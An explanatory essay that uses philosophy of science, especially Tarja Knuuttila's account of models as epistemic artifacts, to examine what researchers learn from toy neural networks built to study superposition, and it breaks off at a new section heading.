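# Models as epistemic artifacts, and what researchers learn by manipulating toy neural networks

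## Scientific models, neural networks and the question between them

A scientific model is something scientists study to learn about something else, which philosophers call the target system, or target. A small wooden car in a wind tunnel is a model, and its target is a full-sized car moving through air. An economist's equations for a market are also a model. In *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, the philosopher Tarja Knuuttila (2021) treats models as epistemic artifacts, meaning objects that people make to gain knowledge by working with them.

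Since 2022, artificial intelligence researchers have been making objects that seem to fit this description well. They train very small neural networks, some with only fifteen adjustable numbers, then change the data or the size of the network, train again and compare the results. They usually do this to learn about large language models, which are networks that produce text and have billions of adjustable numbers.

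The word "model" has two meanings in this field. Machine-learning researchers call any trained network a model, whether or not it stands in for anything. A toy network is also a model in the philosophers' sense, because researchers study it to learn about a larger target network, such as a language model.

### Models and their targets

Scientists first have to learn about the model itself. *Models in Science* (Frigg and Hartmann 2025, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) explains that they do this partly while building it, since no recipe settles which parts fit together. They learn the rest by using the model, because inspection doesn't reveal its properties. Then they have to apply what they have learned to the target, which can go wrong even when they understand the model completely. For example, engineers can measure the water resistance of a 1:100 model ship as precisely as they like,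 but multiplying the result by a hundred does not give the resistance of the real ship. The two quantities are related in a complicated, nonlinear way, and engineers needed a separate study to find that relation.

The usual explanation of how findings about a model carry over to its target is that the model represents the target. On this representational account, a model gives knowledge of its target if it depicts at least some aspects of the target accurately, because scientists can then match parts of the model to parts of the world and translate facts about one into facts about the other. Knuuttila proposes an alternative, the artifactual account, in which the knowledge comes from building and manipulating the model.

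Philosophers use "toy model" for an extremely simplified and distorted model of a target, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Toy models usually predict poorly. Frigg and Hartmann report an ongoing dispute about whether they represent anything, and the same doubt applies to toy neural networks.

### What a layer of a network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, typically in two steps. First, it multiplies the input list x by a grid of numbers W, the weight matrix, and adds another list b, the bias. Then it applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. The most common textbook choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's output is then ReLU(Wx + b).

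If an output has weights 1 and −3 and a bias of 0.5, the input (2, 0) gives a sum of 2.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The input (2, 1) gives a sum of −0.5, which ReLU changes to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

The numbers in a layer's output are its activations, and their count is the layer's dimension. A neuron, in the strict sense, is one of these numbers just after the nonlinear function. ReLU acts on each number separately, so information carried by one neuron passes through without mixing with the rest, which makes training somewhat more likely to line information up with neurons. Other lists of numbers inside a network, such as the word embedding with which a language model encodes a word, have no such preferred entries. One could mix the embedding's entries with a matrix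 and undo the mixing in the next layer, and the network would behave exactly as before.

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network may encode, such as "this patch of the image contains a dog's snout" or "this text is in French". The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that started this line of research. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding network discovered before any chemist did. They settled loosely on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly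 circular. It also refers to a hypothetical network, so it helps little in deciding what the features of an existing network are.

Most work in this area assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions. A layer's activations can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each of the layer's dimensions. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the point moves along that feature's direction. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

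The hypothesis could have been false, because a network could encode information in the size of an activation rather than its direction. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory blog post, gives the example of a neuron on which a small positive value means "cat" and a large one means "dog". The hypothesis also need not hold for every concept. Some language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, though researchers disagree about whether this is one curved feature or several straight ones packed closely together.

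### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A network would be easiest to understand if each feature had its own neuron. Image-recognition networks contain some such dedicated neurons, including ones that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input.

The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation. A network is in superposition when it encodes more features than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Reading the strength of one feature then also picks up a little of any other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to it, an effect that researchers call interference. Interference can be small, because the number of directions that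 can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although people often treat polysemantic neurons as the same thing as superposition, or as proof of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two features and two neurons. If each feature starts on its own neuron and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that a researcher can establish that a neuron is polysemantic by studying that neuron alone, but conclusive evidence of superposition requires identifying more features than there are neurons.

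### Two rare features on one number

Sharing is worthwhile because features are sparse, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues note that, in language, few words refer to Martin Luther King and few belong to a clause describing music. A network with a single number available for both features could set it to +1 when a word refers to King, to −1 when the word belongs to a clause about music, and to 0 otherwise. A later layer can read "King" by applying ReLU to the number, and "music" by flipping the sign and then applying ReLU.

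This works perfectly unless the two features occur together. When they do, as in a sentence about the hymns at King's funeral, +1 and −1 cancel, and the later layer responds as if both features were absent.

How much this matters depends on how often the two features occur together. If each is present for one word in a hundred, independently of the other, both are present for one word in ten thousand. Shi and colleagues work out the general case for features that are either on or off. If each is active with probability p, the shared arrangement has an expected squared error of 2p², because it misses both features whenever they coincide. Reserving the number for King and always reporting music as absent gives an expected squared error of p. When p is one in a hundred, the errors are 0.0002 for sharing and 0.01 for reserving, so sharing has one-fiftieth of the error. The advantage shrinks as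 the features become more common. The two arrangements tie at p = 1/2, and above that sharing is worse.

The ReLU matters as much as the rarity of the features. Without it, the reader is linear, so if its output rises for King it must fall for music, and each feature disturbs the reading of the other every time it appears. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear reader leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, when each feature appears one time in a hundred, only about 1 percent is unexplained.

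The calculation shows that a good shared arrangement exists, but only an experiment can show whether training would find it. The calculation also assumes that the two topics occur independently, and in real text topics tend to occur together.

### The missing list of features

Superposition is hard to demonstrate in a real language model because doing so requires counting the model's features, and nobody has a list of them. Inspecting neurons is a poor substitute. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a given coordinate and said whether they saw a common pattern. They saw one in 80 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for directions chosen at random and 14 percent for randomly assembled sets of sentences. A convincing pattern is therefore weak evidence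 that a researcher has found something that functions as a unit in the network.

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, got around the problem in 2022 by supplying the features themselves. Their inputs are lists of random numbers rather than text or images, with each position defined as one feature. The researchers decide how many features there are and how often each is active, and train a small network to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then recover it. They can then read the direction of every feature from the weight matrix and check whether the directions overlap. They wrote that if a network in these conditions could not encode more features than it had dimensions, one could comfortably dismiss the superposition hypothesis. If it could, superposition would be the "ground truth" about that network rather than just a useful way of describing it.

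Four years later, researchers still don't have the list. Their main tool for estimating features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a large dictionary of candidate directions, using only a few at a time. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and expected even these to fall short of the full inventory by orders of magnitude. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers also haven't yet established how many entries a dictionary should have, and the entries can change from one training run to the next.

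Researchers therefore keep returning to synthetic data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) asked whether the standard tests of sparse autoencoders reward the right thing, and could compare scores with the true answer only on synthetic data. The data came from the generator in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reuses the design of the small 2022 network to study when a network encodes all of its features and when it leaves some out.

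### Two questions about toy networks

Learning by building and manipulating seems to describe this research. The researchers build a network, vary its settings and see what changes, and the experiment involves no particular language model. But Elhage and colleagues made the features in their synthetic data sparse because they believe that features of real text and images are sparse, and they made the features outnumber the dimensions for the same kind of reason. A defender of the representational account could therefore argue that researchers can learn about real networks from the toy network only to the extent that these beliefs are accurate.

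Researchers need a reason to think that what they find in a toy network also holds in a real model. Knowing every weight of a toy network settles what happens in that network, much as the engineers' measurements settle the resistance of the model ship. But the engineers also have a worked-out relation between the small ship and the large one, and Elhage and colleagues had no such relation for neural networks. They thought it fair to say that neural networks show superposition "in at least some regimes", since their toy networks are neural networks, but called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

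## Knuuttila's account of how models give knowledge

Philosophers usually begin their accounts of scientific models with representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised May 2026) opens with a list of things that science represents, from atoms to forest fires, and adds that we learn about the world through these representations. Knuuttila thinks representation is not the best place to begin. She has been developing an alternative since 2002, when she co-wrote a paper about a computer program that analyzes grammar.

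### From a parser to a general account

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which word is the verb and which is its subject. This is harder than it sounds because many words have more than one use. In "the old man the boats", "man" is a verb, and a parser that treats "the old man" as a phrase will find no verb in the sentence.

Knuuttila and Voutilainen (2002), in *A Parser as an Epistemic Artefact*, used a parser as an example of a model that gives knowledge in many ways besides representing something directly. They drew three consequences from treating models as epistemic artifacts. Understanding a model requires knowing what people are trying to do with it. A model has a material form that different people can examine and work on. And a model can itself be something scientists want to know about.

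A linguist could learn from a parser in this way by writing a rule for telling nouns from verbs, running the program on a large body of text, and revising the rule after looking at the sentences the program gets wrong. The linguist would find out which distinctions English grammar depends on, without having to assume that human readers process sentences as the program does. But a parser is a favorable example, because it works on real sentences and the linguist can check each analysis against the sentence itself. An economist whose model contains imaginary buyers and sellers has no such direct check.

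In *Models, Representation, and Mediation*, Knuuttila (2005) extended the idea to models in general. Other philosophers had argued that an account of representation must include the people who use a model and how they interpret it. Knuuttila thought the emphasis on representation was too narrow, because models have many functions and do not come with a fixed relation to a target. Her doctoral dissertation on models as epistemic artifacts appeared the same year.

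### The dilemma about representation

In *Modelling and representing*, Knuuttila (2011) gave the fullest argument against explaining the value of models in terms of representation. She divided existing accounts of representation into two groups and argued that neither explains how models give knowledge.

Structural accounts define representation as a relation between a model and its target, usually isomorphism. Two structures are isomorphic if one can pair their elements one to one in a way that preserves the relations among them. A subway map is isomorphic to the subway network if each station has exactly one dot, and a line joins two dots exactly when the stations are neighbors. A passenger can then count dots on the map to learn how many stops a journey has. Structural accounts are attractive because they explain in one step what representation is and why it gives knowledge.

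Knuuttila collects several objections to the view that a model represents its target by being isomorphic to it. Isomorphism runs in both directions, so if a map represents a network this way, the network also represents the map, which is absurd. Everything is also isomorphic to itself, but a map does not represent itself. And symbols left by an extinct civilization, whatever their structure, represent nothing to us until we know how to interpret them.

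The most damaging objection to structural accounts of scientific models is that they don't allow for inaccurate representation. If representation is isomorphism, a map that leaves out a station doesn't represent the network at all. Yet scientists routinely use models with frictionless surfaces and identical individuals, and most people would say that these represent their targets, though inaccurately. Few working models are accurate enough to count as representations on a structural account.

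User-based accounts add a third element, the person who uses the model. The philosopher Ronald Giere, for example, holds that nothing represents anything by itself, and that scientists use one thing to represent another. This explains why representation runs in one direction, since people use the map to represent the network and not the reverse. It also explains how a representation can be inaccurate, since people can use a map that contains errors.

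If a user's decision is enough to make a model represent its target, representation does not explain why scientists learn from the model. Someone describing a railway accident can put a coin on the table and say that it stands for the train. The coin then represents the train, but nobody can find out how fast the train was going by studying the coin. Some defenders of user-based accounts accept this limitation. The philosopher Mauricio Suárez requires that a model let a competent user draw conclusions about the target, but declines to look for a deeper relation that would explain how it does so.

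Anyone who says that models give knowledge because they represent therefore faces a dilemma. A structural account of representation explains how models give knowledge but excludes most of the models scientists use, while a user-based account includes those models without explaining how they give knowledge.

### Whether other accounts escape it

Some defenders of structural accounts have weakened the required relation. A homomorphism, for example, can send several elements of the target to one element of the model, as when a map shows a station with six platforms as one dot. This allows a model to leave things out, but it doesn't give the relation a direction, at least not in the way a user does. Knuuttila notes that Andreas Bartels, who advocates homomorphism, had to add a separate mechanism to connect the model to its target.

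A more promising response is to combine the two kinds of account. *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation* (Chakravartty 2009) describes the conflict between them as only apparent. In his view, structural accounts, which he calls informational, are about what representations are, while user-based accounts, which he calls functional, are about what people do with them. Knuuttila argues that the conflict is real because, on user-based accounts, what a representation is depends on how people use it.

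She may be right, but a combined account does not need the two sides to agree. It could hold that users decide what a model stands for, and that similarity between the model and its target explains why they learn from it. The coin stands for the train because someone said so, and it is uninformative because it isn't similar to a train in any relevant way. Giere's later work takes roughly this position.

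Knuuttila has two objections to the view that models give knowledge by being similar to their targets. First, users decide which similarities are relevant and how much similarity is enough, so similarity is not an independent test of success. Second, scientists can't inspect the similarity. They can compare the model's results with data, and if the two fit, they may tentatively infer that the model and the target have a similar underlying structure. But the fit doesn't establish this, since quite different structures can produce the same data.

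The second objection is a good one if the question is what justifies scientists in believing a model's results, but it is less convincing if the question is why the model works. When a model ship helps engineers predict how a real ship will behave, part of the reason is that water acts on both in some of the same ways. This was true before anyone had worked out how the two were related, but the engineers could not cite the similarity as evidence until they had established it.

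So the dilemma does not cover every option. It does not rule out the view that similarity explains why some models succeed, or the DEKI account, which Sartori (2026) defends in *Representation and Artefactualism* and which needs neither similarity nor isomorphism. The dilemma does support the narrower conclusion that calling a model a representation of something gives no reason to trust its results.

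### Models as devices for answering questions

Knuuttila's own account starts with how scientists build models. She calls a model an erotetic device (from the Greek word for a question), meaning an artificial system of dependencies that its builders constrain to help answer a particular scientific question. The 2011 paper lists five characteristics that make such a device useful. Its design is constrained, its means of representation affect what people can do with it, its builders aim at certain results, people can manipulate it in some concrete form, and its justification is spread over its construction and use.

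Knuuttila (2020), in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, illustrates constrained design with the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. In the 1920s ecologists often attributed fluctuations in animal populations to changes in the environment. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to know whether the dependence of two species on each other could produce fluctuations without any such changes. He imagined a system that contained only a predator and its prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then in modern notation

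dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = −cy + dxy

Left alone, the prey multiply at rate a and the predators die off at rate c. The terms with xy describe encounters, which reduce the prey and feed the predators. In this system both populations rise and fall forever, so the answer to Volterra's question is yes. Plentiful prey feed more predators, the predators eat most of the prey and then starve, and the prey recover.

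Volterra's model contains only two species and no weather, unlike any real sea. Knuuttila argues that such omissions often make it possible to answer the question, whereas the usual view treats them as shortcomings that ecologists should correct when they can. Adding weather would have spoiled the model for Volterra's purpose, because the fluctuations might then have come from the weather.

Other assumptions came from the mathematics. Differential equations require populations to change continuously, although real fish populations change in whole numbers. To keep the equations manageable, Volterra also treated all members of a species as alike. Knuuttila thinks some philosophers are too generous when they compare a model's assumptions to experimental controls, which remove outside influences to isolate one cause. These mathematical assumptions shape the whole situation being modeled, and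 it can be hard to tell which of them a result depends on. Scientists often can't find out by dropping them one at a time, because the model may not produce a result without them.

### Why the form of a model matters

Knuuttila distinguishes a model's mode from its medium. The mode is the kind of symbol system its builders use, such as equations, diagrams or ordinary language. The medium is the material that carries it, such as ink, a computer or living cells. English, for instance, is a mode, and speech and writing are two media for it.

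Changing the mode can change what scientists can learn from a model. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman rebuilt the Lotka–Volterra model as a simulation of individual animals. The original equations are simpler and easier to solve, but they contain only population totals, so scientists can't use them to study encounters between particular animals. A philosopher who treats both versions as descriptions of one abstract model will miss this difference.

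The medium matters more for some models than for others. Volterra's equations work equally well in chalk or ink. But biologists who wanted to know whether living cells could run a certain feedback loop had to build one out of genes, called the repressilator, because they could not find out by solving equations.

Modelers often begin with the result they want and look for a system that produces it. When equations have worked for one pattern, they try them on similar patterns elsewhere, as scientists in several disciplines have done with the Lotka–Volterra equations. Knuuttila calls this partly opportunistic. It is efficient, but a model's success in producing the expected pattern is then weak evidence for its mechanism, since its builders chose the equations to produce that pattern. She adds that scientists also want unexpected results from a model, and they get these by manipulating it.

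Suppose, for example, that people start fishing and catch both prey and predators at rate k. The prey's growth rate a then falls to a − k, and the predators' death rate c rises to c + k. Dividing the first equation by x gives the prey's growth rate per head, a − by. Over a full cycle the prey return to their starting number, so this rate must average zero, and the average number of predators must be a/b. In the same way, the average number of prey must be c/d.

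With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.01, there are on average 50 prey and 10 predators. Fishing at rate k = 0.2 changes the averages to 70 prey and 8 predators, so killing both species at the same rate leaves more prey than before. Sartori lists this shift toward the prey, the Volterra property, among the model's famous predictions. Few people would guess it from the equations. It is the kind of thing Knuuttila means when she says that scientists learn by working with the relationships built into a model.

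### Meaning inside a model and reference to a target

In 2021, Knuuttila distinguishes between internal and external representation, using a road sign to explain the difference. She draws this distinction in response to the objection that it may seem inconsistent to talk about modes of representation while declining to explain models by representation.

A sign that means "dangerous turn" has that meaning for anyone who knows the system of road signs, even when the sign is in a warehouse. This is internal representation. When a road crew puts the sign up just before a sharp bend, it also represents that bend. This is external representation, and it depends on where the sign stands. If the crew put it up on a straight road by mistake, drivers would still understand the sign but would be misinformed about the road.

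In Volterra's equations, x means the number of prey in the same internal sense. A reader has to know this to follow the model, even if x describes no real population. The symbols in a model always represent something internally, but it does not follow that the model represents anything in the world. Knuuttila suspects that philosophers have confused these two kinds of representation, and that this partly explains why they are so sure that modeling must be about representing targets.

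### Where the justification comes from

None of this is yet a reason to believe that fishing would increase the prey in a real sea. The traditional answer is that the result holds for real fish if the model resembles them in the relevant ways. Knuuttila (2020) objects that this answer is too easy, because scientists can't compare a model with its target independently of all their ways of representing that target.

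On Knuuttila's account, a model's justification is distributed. Part of it is built into the model, an idea she takes from the philosopher Marcel Boumans. Volterra, for example, built his model from well-tested mathematics and the knowledge that predators need prey to survive. The rest comes from comparing the model's results with other models, experiments, observations and background theory. She calls this triangulation and says it is usually indirect and inconclusive. Scientists often adjust a model and the data to fit each other, so she treats a good fit as a result of their work rather than a foundation for it.

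The knowledge that predators eat prey gives some support to the results of Volterra's model, but the assumption that all fish are alike gives none, because Volterra adopted it for convenience. How much built-in justification a result has therefore depends on which assumptions it needs, and Knuuttila points out that these can be hard to identify.

A defender of the representational account might say that triangulation is how scientists check whether a model represents its target. Ecologists, for example, compare the predicted effect of fishing with records of catches to see whether real populations behave as the model's do. Knuuttila could agree with this, but she disagrees about when scientists gain knowledge. On the representational account, they have knowledge of the target once they have an accurate model of it, whereas on hers they have already learned a good deal by building and using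 the model. If they can later show that it represents the target, that is a further result with its own evidence.

### Tobin's model of money and income

Knuuttila's 2021 paper has two case studies, one on the repressilator and one on an economic model that its own author did not believe. In the 1950s and 1960s, Milton Friedman and other Monetarists argued that changes in the money supply are the main cause of changes in total income, measured in current prices. Their most important evidence was that, over the business cycle, the stock of money and its growth rate tended to reach their turning points before income did.

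Critics replied that one thing can come before another without causing it. In 1970 the economist James Tobin accepted Friedman's findings about timing and asked whether a completely different mechanism could produce them. He built two imaginary economies. In the "Friedmanian" one, the authorities set the money supply independently. In the "ultra-Keynesian" one, investment and government spending determine income, and the money supply adjusts to the needs of trade. The second economy also showed the pattern Friedman had found, with turning points in money coming before those in income.

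A much simpler case than Tobin's shows how this can happen. Suppose that income rises and falls in a regular four-year cycle, and that the stock of money responds to it immediately, so that both peak together. The money stock grows fastest midway between its trough and its peak, a year before the peak. An economist who compares the growth of money with the level of income will find that money growth reaches its peaks and troughs a year before income does, even though income is driving money.

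The stock of money can also turn early if it responds to how fast income is rising as well as to its level. This might happen if firms borrow to fill their warehouses when business picks up. Let income be Y = sin t, let Y′ be its rate of change, and let the stock of money be M = Y + Y′. Then M = sin t + cos t, which peaks an eighth of a cycle before Y, or six months in a four-year cycle.

Tobin concluded that all the timing evidence Friedman had reported was consistent with the ultra-Keynesian model. Such timing is evidence that money drives income only if different timing would be expected in an economy where it doesn't. Tobin's model is a counterexample, an economy of that kind with the same timing, so the timing can't be used to decide between the two mechanisms.

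The ultra-Keynesian economy does not resemble a real one, since its price level is fixed and its investors ignore interest rates, but for this purpose it does not have to. Tobin wrote that he did not believe the model. Friedman objected that its equation for the demand for money was not genuinely Keynesian, and Tobin answered that one should judge the equation as part of the whole model. Friedman's objection would have been serious if Tobin had been trying to represent Keynes's theory, but it does little harm to the model as a counterexample.

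However, Tobin established possibility in only one sense. He showed that the timing is compatible with a system in which money has no causal role, but not that a real economy could work like that. If it couldn't, a Monetarist might fairly say that the timing still favors money as the cause over any realistic alternative. Knuuttila treats whether the system is economically conceivable as a separate question. No economic laws would settle it, but economists from Knut Wicksell in the nineteenth century to Nicholas Kaldor and the Post-Keynesians have developed theories in which the supply of money responds to the economy. These theories, rather than Tobin's own model, make his mechanism look less far-fetched.

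The example shows that economists can learn from a model with an unrealistic mechanism. Accuracy still matters, because Tobin's argument would have failed if the model had not reproduced the timing that Friedman found. Knuuttila distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, using terms from Weisberg. A model has dynamical fidelity if its output matches the phenomenon, and representational fidelity if its internal structure matches the causes of the phenomenon. Tobin needed only dynamical fidelity. A claim that the supply of money really is passive in the United States would need representational fidelity, which nothing in the model provides.

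Knuuttila (2017), in *Imagination extended and embedded*, makes a similar point about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which black and white checkers move around a board. The model showed that even a small preference for neighbors of one's own color could lead to strongly segregated areas. Knuuttila considers this closer to a demonstration than to a depiction of an imaginary city. A sociologist can conclude from it that strong segregation doesn't prove strong prejudice, but has to study a particular city to say why it is segregated.

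### What Knuuttila does and does not deny

Knuuttila wrote in 2011 that her account is "not directed against representation per se", and that scientists often have good reasons to think they have depicted real targets adequately. She also tends to support user-based accounts of representation, though she doubts that they explain how models give knowledge.

Knuuttila readily describes one model, the San Francisco Bay model, as an imitation of a particular target. It covers an acre and a half and uses flowing water to simulate the bay's tides and rivers. It showed that a plan to dam the bay would be disastrous, and the dams were never built. Knuuttila doesn't claim that people learned this without the model resembling the bay, and she notes that building it took a lot of theoretical knowledge of various kinds.

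Knuuttila denies that scientists can learn from a model only if it reproduces some part of the world at least partly accurately. Tobin's model is meant to be a counterexample. She also denies that representation can justify a model's results. If a model does represent a real target, she wrote in 2021, this is "always an accomplishment to be independently justified". Someone who argues that we can trust what a model shows about the dams because it represents the bay has the argument backwards, since the reasons for trusting the model are also the reasons for saying that it represents the bay.

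### Sanches de Oliveira's more radical version

In *Representationalism is a dead end*, Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira (2018) argued that philosophers should stop using representation to explain models altogether, because the representational view doesn't work and nobody needs it. The view holds that models are representations and that they teach us things because they represent. Sanches de Oliveira argued that every way of spelling out the view makes these two claims conflict.

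The conflict shows in models that are badly wrong about their targets but still useful. If a thing must be fairly accurate to count as a representation, such a model isn't one, so not all models are representations. If a thing counts as a representation whenever people use it as one, such a model qualifies, but so does a useless model, and representation no longer explains why we learn from the first and not the second. Philosophers have worked hard to explain how misrepresentation can be useful. Sanches de Oliveira suggests that the puzzle may exist only because they assumed that models work by representing.

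This is close to Knuuttila's dilemma, and a combined account resolves it in the same way. On this account, users make a model a representation, and its similarities to the target make it useful even if it is wrong in other respects. The argument also allows that researchers learn from some models because they represent and from others in different ways. So it counts against a single explanation for all models, but it doesn't show that representation never explains how a model gives knowledge.

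Sanches de Oliveira has since developed a positive view, radical artifactualism, which treats models as tools in the same sense as hammers. People understand a hammer by learning what they can do with it, not by asking what it represents. On this view, Knuuttila's account is only partly artifactualist, since she still describes models in terms of representational modes and media.

If models don't represent, something else must explain why working with one thing teaches us about another. Sanches de Oliveira argues that people can do similar things with both. A butter knife can replace a screwdriver without representing one, because it can also turn a screw. The Phillips–Newlyn machine, a model in which colored water flows between tanks, is useful to economists because changing the flow of water is in some ways like changing taxes or investment in an economy.

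In *Models, representation, and idealization*, Zamora Bonilla argues against Sanches de Oliveira that models represent the world as well as helping people draw conclusions, and that scientists can bring these representations closer to the truth.

This dispute is partly about words. An economist who opens a valve on the machine and concludes that a tax cut will raise spending relies on the valve and the tax having corresponding effects. One philosopher will call that correspondence representation, and another similarity in action. Either way, the correspondence may not hold, and the economist can't check this by opening the valve again.

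## Building the toy network: what the designers put in

Elhage and colleagues decided in advance on the data, the number of dimensions and the form of the calculation in their toy network, and left only the weights and biases to training. An experiment can't test what its designers fixed, so it matters what they fixed and why.

Two equations describe the network:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. The weight matrix W compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers. The transpose Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, expands h back to n numbers. The network then adds a bias b and applies ReLU to get x′, its reconstruction of x.

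### The data and the loss

Elhage and colleagues imagine a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, and x stands for that network's activations. The toy network therefore receives features that have already been detected, so it can't show how a network detects a reference to Martin Luther King in a string of letters.

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse because they believe real features are sparse. They can vary S to see what changes as features become rarer, but this can't show how rare the features of real text are, which they list as an open question. They had no similar reason for choosing a uniform distribution, which they call arbitrary, and they say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural.

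The features are also independent, so knowing that one is active doesn't help predict the others. This makes the data easy to analyze, but researchers can't use it to test whether a network arranges related features, such as "French" and "Paris", differently from unrelated ones. The designers tested that in separate experiments with correlated features.

The designers made the number of features, n, larger than the number of dimensions, m, compressing 20 features into 5 dimensions or 80 into 20. They did this because the number of features that might be useful to a real network is enormous. If m were as large as n, the network could give every feature its own dimension and copy the input perfectly. With too few dimensions, it has to drop some features or make them share dimensions, and training shows which it does. But the designers created this shortage, so the toy network is not evidence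 that language models have one.

Features also differ in importance. A network that has to tell dog breeds apart gains more from detecting floppy ears than from detecting most other things. The designers gave each feature a weight Iᵢ in the loss, which they sum over all inputs and features:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment the importance weights are Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so each feature counts 70 percent as much in the loss as the one before it. This lets researchers see which features a network drops first. In a language model, a feature matters because it helps to predict the next word, and the training loss doesn't measure whether anyone could recover its value. The toy network can't show how much a language model gains from keeping its features recoverable.

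### The network's parts

The compression step h = Wx gives every feature a direction, its column Wᵢ in the matrix W. The designers chose this step because features are directions under the superposition hypothesis. This choice builds the linear representation hypothesis into the toy network, so experiments on the network can't test it.

The designers reused W, transposed, to read the features back so that each feature would have only one direction. With separate matrices for writing and reading, a researcher would have to choose which of two directions to treat as the feature's own. With a single matrix, the length of Wᵢ shows whether the network stores feature i, and the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ shows how strongly features i and j interfere. A matrix's transpose also exactly undoes it if its directions have length 1 and are all at right angles, and the designers expected it to come close when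 they are nearly so. The drawback is that interference must be equal in both directions, because Wᵢ · Wⱼ = Wⱼ · Wᵢ, so the network can't use unequal interference to protect one feature more than another.

The toy network has a ReLU at its output because real networks apply a nonlinear function when they compute with features. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If the first feature is 0.8 and the others are zero, Wᵀh is (0.8, −0.4, −0.4), and ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0, 0), which matches the input.

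To check that the ReLU makes the difference, the designers also trained an otherwise identical linear network without it. Earlier work had shown that such a network stores the m most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse they are. If the ReLU network stores more than m features, the ReLU must be responsible.

However, a single layer with a ReLU can recover less from h than the algorithms used in compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers sparse lists from a small number of measurements. Those algorithms solve an optimization problem for each list. The toy network shows what one simple layer can recover from h, which may be less than h contains. The choice of ReLU matters too. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, which replicated several of the experiments, reported that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with other activation functions.

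The bias lets the network output a constant for a feature it doesn't store. The best constant is the feature's average value, (1 − S)/2, which is 0.05 when S is 0.9. A negative bias turned out to help with superposition too. If five directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors have a dot product of about 0.31, so a feature with value 0.8 causes a false reading of about 0.25 on each of its two neighbors. A bias of −0.25 removes both false readings, but it also lowers the correct reading to 0.55.

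### What is left for training

With five features and two dimensions, W has ten entries and b has five, so training adjusts fifteen numbers. The design does not require features to share dimensions. Training can shrink a feature's direction to zero, give the feature a dimension of its own, or make its direction overlap with others. The designers chose conditions in which sharing could lower the loss, but left the outcome to training.

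Researchers can't use this network to study why neurons are polysemantic, because its hidden layer has no neurons in the strict sense. The individual numbers in h, like those in a word embedding, have no special meaning, since rotating all the directions in W together leaves the output the same. The designers had to change the network to study neurons.

### A hidden ReLU with nothing to do

The designers first tried applying ReLU to the hidden layer as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx), while keeping the task of copying the input. They used ten features and five neurons. Because such small networks were hard to train well, they trained 1,000 at each sparsity level and examined the one with the lowest loss.

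When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active at most 4 percent of the time, each feature used a pair of neurons. The five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, repeated these experiments and got the same results.

But the hidden ReLU didn't help the network, because copying a number doesn't require a nonlinear step and a ReLU in the middle can only do harm by erasing negative values. When the designers gave the hidden layer a bias, training made every bias positive. With a bias of 1, for example, a neuron whose sum would have been −0.3 has an activation of 0.7, which passes through the ReLU unchanged, and the output layer can then subtract the 1. When they removed the bias but used enough features, training produced a substitute bias by averaging over many of the features.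 They concluded that the network would use the hidden ReLU only if forced to, and called this a significant mark against studying it.

The designers learned something by building the toy network, as one would expect from Knuuttila's account. Adding the ReLU made the network more like the layers of a language model that contain neurons, but the network was a poor tool for studying neurons. A defender of the representational account could reply that the task was the unrealistic part, since real layers compute things and don't merely copy them, and that the designers improved the network by correcting this. That fairly describes what they did next, but they found the fault by looking at how their own network behaved after training, without comparing it to a language model.

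### Computing absolute values

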